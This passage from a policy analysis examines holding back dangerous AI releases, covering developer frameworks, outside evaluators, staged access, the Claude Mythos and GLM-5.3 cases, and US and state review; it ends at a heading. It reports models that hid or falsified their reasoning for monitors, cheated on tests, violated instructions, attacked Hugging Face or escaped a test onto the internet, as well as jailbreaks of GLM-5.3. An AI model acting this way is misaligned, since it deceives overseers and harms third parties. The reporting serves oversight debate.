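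Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models, those that cross its threshold for automated research, in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it believes it has lost the lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against rivals that lack strong safety measures, which is probably when the pressure to release is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

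It argues that if one careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This may be a reasonable argument for continuing to train models, but it does much less to justify publishing weights. A developer can keep the weights private and still train and study the model, so it does not have to fall behind in research, though it may lose users to an open competitor.

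Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, and that safety experts were divided over the new framework. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The framework's clause on rivals' releases lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

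The requirement to stay more protective than a rival barely constrains OpenAI if the rival has published its weights. Almost any hosted service with account checks and filters is more protective than a model that anyone can download and retrain, so a single open release could, in principle, let OpenAI relax the safeguards on its hosted models considerably. The main restraint would then be the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. OpenAI also reviews what other companies have deployed when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, so rivals can influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

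### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators can find things the developer missed, but their access is often poor. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings. At the highest level, they can examine everything and fine-tune the model. Most evaluators work at or near the lowest level, often for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

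An evaluator who can only prompt an open-weight model before its release has less access than the public will have afterwards. To test what the public could do with the weights, the evaluator needs to be able to at least fine-tune them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access could expose trade secrets and take up staff time. They think developers can manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms.

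Evaluators also need to be able to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text only for confidential material. The check did not lead METR to change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

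Newer arrangements go further. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with two others.

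| Evaluators | What they can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee could see | Their own reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the scope each has agreed | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The reports, nearly unredacted | Public comments that leave out confidential information |
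| METR on DeepSeek and Qwen models, 2025 | The models, without the companies' involvement | Whatever METR chooses |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Its policy requires a full review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times and approves the reviewers. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days, so their comments may arrive too late to affect a decision.

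None of these groups can stop a release. OpenAI treats independent evaluations as a supplement to its own, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, whatever a reviewer concludes. Evaluators have some influence because they can embarrass a company by disagreeing in public, as METR did over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They have more if they publish before the release. But a company can decline to invite a critical evaluator back. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes one source of pressure, but it still relies on companies for access and free use of their models.

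METR could assess DeepSeek's and Qwen's models without an invitation, which is an advantage of open weights. But such assessments come after publication, too late for a bad result to prevent it.

### Staff who object

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use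 only, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

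The report is worth taking seriously because these employees may know things about the models that outsiders don't. Still, the sources are anonymous, "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces, and the account contains no test results that anyone could check. Anthropic's point about internal use is sound, since an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. But it does little to address the worry about executives, because the same executives decide how to use models internally.

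An employee who disagrees with a release can raise the matter inside the company. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach of its framework and promises to investigate. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and offers more than one recipient, including a board member when the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promises protection from retaliation for people who report, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

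The company can change these rules, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also gives some employees legal protection. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act does not protect every engineer and does not list the press as a recipient, so the people who spoke to Axios may have had good reason to stay anonymous. Neither the law nor the company policies let an employee who objects delay the release.

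### Should developers judge their own models?

The people who decide on a release stand to gain a lot from it. A delay costs revenue and may send customers to a competitor. Investors add to the pressure, now that Anthropic has listed its shares and OpenAI is considering a listing. Executives may still act on a frightening result, as OpenAI did with its expensive pauses over Astra. The conflict of interest is likely to matter more when a result is borderline, because an executive can then choose the more convenient interpretation in good faith.

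The strongest argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they know their models best. They have the training data, months of experience with earlier versions and the staff to run new tests at once. OpenAI needed a few days of testing to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, while an outside team might have spent that long arranging access. An outside decision-maker could also be too cautious, because people would blame it for a disaster but hardly notice the benefits it delayed.

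But a developer can know its model better than anyone else and still misjudge it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Outsiders might have made the same mistake, but a company's confidence in its own model is not enough to rely on.

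A developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason for it to run the tests and write the first assessment, but it doesn't justify letting management also appoint the advisers, choose the thresholds and make the final decision. The developer could share what it knows with someone who has no stake in the launch. That person should at least be able to require more tests before an irreversible release, even if the company still makes the final decision. Anthropic goes further in its own policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate.

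## Delay, restricted access and staged release

A developer with a worrying test result has options between publishing the model and cancelling it. It can postpone the release, give the model to a few vetted users, or offer the public a hosted version with some functions blocked. It can also do these in sequence and decide at each step whether to go further. Each option costs money and keeps a useful tool from some people, so the developer should know what it hopes to gain.

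### What a delay can buy

If a model can find flaws in widely used software, delaying its release mainly helps by allowing time to patch them. The software's makers can use the model to fix the flaws, provided they get it before attackers get something similar. The delay has to be long enough for the makers to write the fixes and for users to install them. Delay does much less against biological weapons, because new defences may take years to develop.

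A developer may also need time to test the model. It can take weeks to retrain it as an attacker would, or to arrange proper access for outside evaluators. The developer can do both while releasing the model only to the testers.

To get evidence from monitored use, the developer has to give people access to the model. On a hosted service, it can see what users attempt, how often its filters fail, and how often they block harmless users. This evidence helps a company run a hosted service but gives much weaker support for publishing weights. Six months of hosting without incident would not show that the weights were safe to publish, because careful attackers have good reason to avoid a service that records their requests, and its users cannot remove the model's refusals as someone with the weights can.

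### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders time. According to Thinking Machines' summary, when Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. The model had also written working exploits without human guidance. Particle News lists some of the vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a chain of Linux flaws that let an attacker take full control of a machine.

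Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and warned that the abilities could severely damage economies, public safety and national security. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared more large-scale AI-driven attacks within the year. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work.

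Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’* reports that Anthropic expected the partners to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage practice attacks on their systems.

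Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Defenders therefore used their early access, but the number of flaws found does not measure how much safer they became, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

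The restriction had a second purpose. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough* reported in April that Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but wanted to use it to develop safeguards that would let it release similar models. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class.

The main change was in the safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when a user asks Fable 5 about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic passes the request to a different model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without some of these safeguards. Anthropic released it first to selected partners, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic did not design it to be "safe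 for general use".

A developer that wants to publish weights can copy the first part of this plan but not the second. Anthropic can pass a question to another model only because the question arrives at its own servers. If it published Fable 5's weights, anyone who downloaded them could skip that step and would probably have something close to Mythos 5. An open-weight developer therefore has to wait until the world can cope with the model's full abilities, or until it has removed the dangerous ones from the weights.

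### GLM-5.3

Z.AI tried a much shorter delay with GLM-5.3, a model it did intend to publish. It announced the model on 14 August 2026, and Baptista and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that it would release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. GLM-5.3 still scored well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, at 54.4% against 78.0%. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that this was, as far as Wagner knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. Concordia AI later co-wrote its release framework with Z.AI, so it is not a disinterested observer.

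The delay applied mainly to the weights. Z.AI said it would limit the model's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme, and that selected security partners would evaluate the model first in controlled settings. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among those who had worked with Z.AI on trials of the model. But by 18 August other customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.AI's API, according to the technology company noze.

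Z.AI also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the main one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives its size as 320 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. The smaller model may be much worse at hacking, but holding back only the largest model in a family can miss some of the danger.

On 28 August Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. The company said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported the next day. The licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted service. This requirement would not cover a criminal group that downloaded the model, and such a group would be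 unlikely to comply even if it did.

#### What the review covered

Z.AI told Reuters that its safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to refuse malicious tasks. Much of this safety work would protect only the hosted version, because anyone running a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the published weights.

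The refusals were weak even in an unmodified copy. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

The review itself is hard to judge. Z.AI's model card reports how good GLM-5.3 is at hacking and describes the conditions of its capability benchmarks in detail, down to the time limits and sampling settings. But it contains no results from the two-week review, no list of the harms the reviewers considered, no indication of whether anyone retrained the model to remove its refusals, and no explanation of why Z.AI decided after the review that it could publish the weights.

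Outsiders published their assessments of GLM-5.3 only after Z.AI had released the weights, too late to influence that decision. The US government's CAISI published one on 17 September, 20 days after the release, and Fasano and colleagues followed on 29 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). On the same day, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model carried out some multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions.

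#### How many flaws had been fixed?

Z.AI opened a public register of vulnerabilities on the day it announced the model. When noze read it on 18 August, the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 that Z.AI rated high or critical. Z.AI had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 findings, about 2%. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which means the finders kept the details private, normally to give maintainers time to act.

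Neither figure shows how many flaws remained unfixed on 28 August. Maintainers may have already repaired some of the embargoed flaws, and disclosing a flaw doesn't guarantee a repair. To clear the whole embargoed list by that date, maintainers would have had to deal with about 238 findings a day.

The findings also come from a large joint effort, so they are not a clean measure of what GLM-5.3 can do alone. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%. Axios attributes the findings to Z.AI's "GLM models", which could include older ones.

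Checking the findings also takes human time. The paper on CyberGym, the test of finding software flaws, describes a search in which AI agents produced 759 crashes. Manual checking confirmed nine zero-days among them, or about one for every 84 crashes. Z.AI's listed findings had presumably been through some checking, so this ratio may not apply to them, but noze is right to warn that a better flaw-finder can leave maintainers with a longer queue.

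#### Could two weeks have been enough?

Two weeks is probably enough for some useful tests. A developer can remove a model's refusals in days and rerun its hacking benchmarks. It might also have time for a modest attempt to improve the model's hacking. Outside evaluators could have worked in parallel if they had received the weights on the first day. But two weeks leaves little time to act on a bad finding, for instance by changing the model and repeating the tests.

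The fortnight's delay was almost certainly too short for maintainers to patch the flaws. The flaws in the register existed before 14 August, so some maintainers may have had longer, but most of the findings were still under embargo ten days before the release. After 28 August, anyone with enough computing power could run the same model on the same 269 projects and might find the same flaws.

Commey's model of the race between attackers and defenders gives a rough idea of how much the length of a head start matters. Suppose defenders finish protecting themselves at a rate of d per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of a per year. The chance that defenders finish first, and within a head start of t years, is then

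d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)t)).

At Commey's illustrative rates (roughly d = 2.4 and a = 0.95), defenders' chance of success falls from about 70% with a one-year head start to about 9% with a two-week one. Some defenders would work faster than Commey assumes, but they would have to be several times as fast to have a good chance with only two weeks.

The Glasswing partners had longer, with 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. The same formula gives about 52% for that period. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up by then. It built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Anthropic's analysis as quoted by the technology blog Donweb.

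### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access gradually and learn from each group of users, rather than impose a single delay. The table shows what the company wants from each group.

| Who gets access | Form of access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Early use of the hosted model | Find weaknesses, fix them and anticipate misuse |
| Vetted defenders | Hosted fine-tuning | Build tools that detect or block attacks |
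| Vetted safety researchers | The model's internal workings | Study how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
| The public | Monitored use of the hosted model | Learn how people misuse it, and give others time to prepare |

At each stage, Thinking Machines wants to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. It may publish the weights after the earlier stages, but it does not assume that it will.

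Fine-tuning lets defenders train a model for a specific task, which early access to the finished model alone does not. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to check text against a written safety policy. Thinking Machines, which sells a service called Tinker for fine-tuning models on its servers, acknowledges that fine-tuning also lets malicious customers get more out of a model, but considers this less risky than publishing the weights. The company has a commercial interest in making hosted fine-tuning a standard step in staged release.

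The research stage carries a different risk, because researchers who study the model on their own machines need a copy of the weights, and a single leak would end the staged release. A developer can reduce this risk by letting researchers work on its computers instead, though they would lose some independence.

Each expansion of access that helps defenders also adds people who could misuse the model, and Thinking Machines has no settled rule for when the benefit justifies the risk. It acknowledges that it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, or which changes in capability or accessibility should halt the staged release. It also has not defined how to measure whether society is ready.

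These are the hardest parts of the decision. A developer that leaves them unsettled can go through every stage on schedule and still publish a dangerous model, because nothing counted as a reason to stop. The company also points out that moving slowly doesn't solve the problem, because what defenders learn from an old model may no longer be relevant once attackers have a better one.

### What a usable hold would specify

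A hold on release needs to be specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the developer kept to it. The entries below are for an invented open-weight model that is good at writing exploits, and the numbers are only examples.

| What the developer writes down | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The weights of this model and of any smaller version trained from it |
| Trigger | A retrained copy solved 45% of a set of unpublished exploit tasks; before testing, the developer had set a limit of 35% |
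| Owner | The head of safety can extend the hold; only a committee of the board can lift it |
| Evidence needed to lift it | Either a changed model that stays below 35% after the same retraining, or proof that defenders have closed most of the holes the model can find |
| Review date | 60 days after the hold begins; the hold continues if the evidence is missing |

Both Anthropic and Z.AI acted on alarming abilities, but neither pointed to a published numerical limit that its model had passed. Z.AI could have set one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company deliberately rewarded the model in training for finding security flaws, and that the model's ability to exploit them then grew more than the company had intended. A developer that trains a model to find flaws should decide beforehand what level of exploitation ability would stop the release. The rule for stopping should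 also cover unclear test results.

The person who can lift a hold should not be the one whose launch it delays. For example, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea called Z.ai's commercial footing "completely unsustainable" (quoted in eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). There is no evidence that money influenced the release date, but executives of a company that is losing money will find it harder to extend a hold. Each hold should also have a single named owner, so that it doesn't end because every department assumed another was watching it.

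The evidence a developer needs depends on the purpose of the hold. If the hold was for testing, the developer needs the test results, ideally with an outside evaluator's opinion of them. If it was for patching, the developer needs to know how many serious flaws maintainers have fixed and how many users have installed the fixes. It should then run the model on the repaired software. If the model keeps finding new critical flaws as quickly as before, defenders have not caught up, however many old ones they have fixed.

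A lack of attempted misuse during monitored use is weak evidence that releasing a model's weights would be safe, because the most capable attackers may be waiting for that release. A rise in attempted misuse is still a good reason to extend the delay.

**Review date.** Z.AI announced a publication date for the weights before it had finished the review, so it could have changed its mind only by breaking a public promise to its users. Announcing a review date instead would let the developer publish, wait longer or keep the model hosted indefinitely without breaking its word. It would also protect users from a hold that continues only because nobody reconsiders it. Some events should bring the review forward, such as a rival's release of an equally capable open-weight model or the discovery of a cheaper way to retrain this one.

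Under the framework that Z.AI later wrote with Concordia AI, a model in the yellow zone would stay restricted for now. A hold of this kind would add a rule for who decides when to end the restriction and on what grounds.

The developer should publish as much about the hold as it safely can. It may have to keep the test questions and unpatched flaws secret, but it can normally reveal the trigger, the owner's position and the review date. When it lifts the hold, it should report the result that justified doing so. Z.AI could have done this for GLM-5.3 in a page or two.

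### Defenders left out and rivals who publish anyway

Restricting access to a model can exclude defenders who need it. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers should also have advanced tools, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models. Even after its June expansion, Glasswing covered only around 200 organisations, while Z.AI's register alone lists flaws in 269 projects. This comparison somewhat understates Glasswing's reach, because a member such as the Linux Foundation can help many projects at once. But a programme that begins with some of the world's largest companies will reach volunteer maintainers late, if at all.

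If restricted access leaves out too many defenders, the best response is to give more of them access, which a developer can usually do without releasing the weights to everyone. Z.AI started an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects and give defenders access to its model. A developer could run such a programme just as well while delaying a release as afterwards.

Hosted access would not help every defender. As noze points out, an organisation whose code must not leave its own network can't use a model that exists only as a hosted service. Hugging Face was in a similar position when it was broken into, and relied on GLM-5.2 running on its own machines. A developer could lend such organisations copies of the weights under contract. This would carry some risk of a leak, but less risk than publishing the weights.

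Rivals are a more serious difficulty because a careful developer cannot control them. *Beyond the Binary* warned in 2025 that after minimal evaluation, one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous for open release. Three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Neither OpenAI's warning nor Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos prevented the release of GLM-5.3.

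A hold gives defenders time they can use even if a rival later behaves carelessly. Anthropic gave its partners 143 days with Mythos Preview before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, close to the lower end of the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI had measured for open models. Anthropic's restrictions still had value after that release, because Mythos 5 scored far higher than GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws.

Delaying release so that defenders can patch vulnerabilities becomes less useful as rivals catch up, so a developer should expect to have months rather than years and start helping defenders on the first day. When a comparable open model appears, the developer should reassess how much risk releasing its own weights would add. A rival's release doesn't justify publishing weights that would still add a lot of risk, but if they would add very little, continuing to withhold them may mostly deprive legitimate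 users.

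## Government review before release

A developer can usually lift its own hold on a release at any time, so only a government can make a bad test result binding. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. China checks AI services before they open to the public and has proposed export rules that could also affect the publication of weights.

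| Rules | Models covered | Who tests | Who can delay or block a release | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework, 2026 | Hosted models with leading abilities that threaten national security | Federal officials, if the developer volunteers the model | Nobody on paper, though companies have obeyed White House requests | Left out in August |
| California's SB 53, in force | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer | Nobody | Included |
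| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | The developer | Nobody | Included |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office can also test | No approval in advance, but the AI Office can restrict a model | Included once they pose systemic risk |
| China's rules for AI services | Services offered to the Chinese public | The provider, with checks by regulators | The internet regulator | Included if someone offers them as a public service |

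### What Washington decided in 2024

The US government studied open-weight models well before it had a way of reviewing them. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, delivered the report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

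NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about what open models can do, compare it with "thresholds of concern", and act if a model crossed them. NTIA thought collecting the evidence might include compelling developers to accept audits. It also wanted the government to encourage research that uses open models.

NTIA's advice was sensible at the time. The later jump in hacking ability from gpt-oss to GLM-5.3 is the kind of change it wanted the government to watch for. President Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's review scheme left out the models NTIA had studied.

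### The order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration at first opposed most AI regulation, but changed course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models without being able to block them.

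Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, largely follows that approach. It instructs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers.

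Developers can then ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order does not require developers to do any of this. Under one clause, its section on AI models also cannot be read as authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them.

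Under the order, the 30 days end on the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If partners are due to get a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public's. A developer that publishes weights without a partner stage would have no date for setting the start of the 30 days.

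Classifying the threshold makes sense because a public list of test tasks could help attackers and let developers train on the answers. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA would consider a model covered if OpenAI rated it Critical. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help a novice grow a pathogen would not be covered.

The order may still have laid useful groundwork for a stricter law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a mandatory scheme would need a government benchmark for detecting when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the order starts to build one. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If the clearinghouse works, it could make a hold more productive,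 because defenders would be less likely to duplicate each other's work.

### How voluntary is it?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned, because the government had asked it to limit the release. The company shared the partners' names with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the request delayed general access by at least 12 days.

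The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank leans left, but the criticism also comes from the right. One writer predicted an involuntary approval regime when Trump signed the order, and said in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had confirmed the prediction.

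The administration has more influence over AI releases than legal authority to control them. Just Security, a legal affairs site, points out that the government could not lawfully impose licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and expects courts would quickly block an attempt. OpenAI never tested this because it complied with a request. A company that depends on federal contracts and export decisions has good reasons to comply too.

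This informal pressure might work on an American company planning to publish a model's weights, but only before publication, because US export rules generally do not cover software that is already freely available to the public. An official who wanted to use those rules would have to learn of the danger in time to act, which is difficult if nobody in government has tested the model.

### The unpublished August framework

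The administration presented the details of the voluntary scheme to AI companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Various officials conduct the review, and no single office is in charge. Companies have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

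The framework excludes open models. Under one of its clauses, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after developers release them.

Within days, reports suggested that this might change. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials had told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

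The administration has not published a framework that includes them. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* found in September that companies still did not know how to define a covered model. They were also working largely from memory, because the White House had not let them copy the final document. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the framework's coverage as unresolved. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The August exclusion is therefore the last position reporters have been able to establish.

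The administration has not given a public reason for the exclusion. Tech Brew suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by the chip company Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms. They wanted to stop possible restrictions on Chinese open models, and MacCarthy thinks they achieved more than they needed to.

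During a cybersecurity test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the August framework's exclusion, that plan could exempt version 1.2 from review, even though Meta could no longer correct the model once its weights were public. The framework is also unclear about models that a developer hosts for some weeks before publishing the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

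Some open-weight developers are unhappy about being left out of the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some companies are unsure whether they could submit an open model if they wanted to. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others think the exclusion helps smaller companies catch up by sparing them the review.

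A scheme that relied on American goodwill could hardly have covered Chinese developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that "this was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Restricting the use of Chinese models in the United States would need other tools.

### California and New York

States have gone further than the federal government in imposing duties on developers, but neither of the two main state laws gives the state power to stop a release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer of a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It does not exempt open-weight models, and it treats making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment.

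A covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer, meaning one that earned more than $500 million with its affiliates in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone may be in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

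SB 53 can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. If a developer's framework commits it to withhold any open-weight model that exceeds a stated score, releasing such a model could break the law. The developer can avoid this by writing a vaguer framework, or by changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. The law may therefore discourage companies from making precise promises.

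New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

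With the ban gone, New York and California both rely mainly on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish and follow safety frameworks. Disclosure helps outsiders judge a developer, but a regulator that gets the information on release day can't use it to keep the weights private. A complete framework may also leave risks too high. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for companies, based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on SB 53, and warned that it did not think the document reduced risks to acceptable levels.

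The revenue limit creates a gap for open-weight models. A young company that earns far less than $500 million a year can publish a model that millions of people download. In California, it would still have to file the basic transparency report if it had used enough computing power, but not a safety framework or a summary of catastrophic risk.

### Three proposals in Congress

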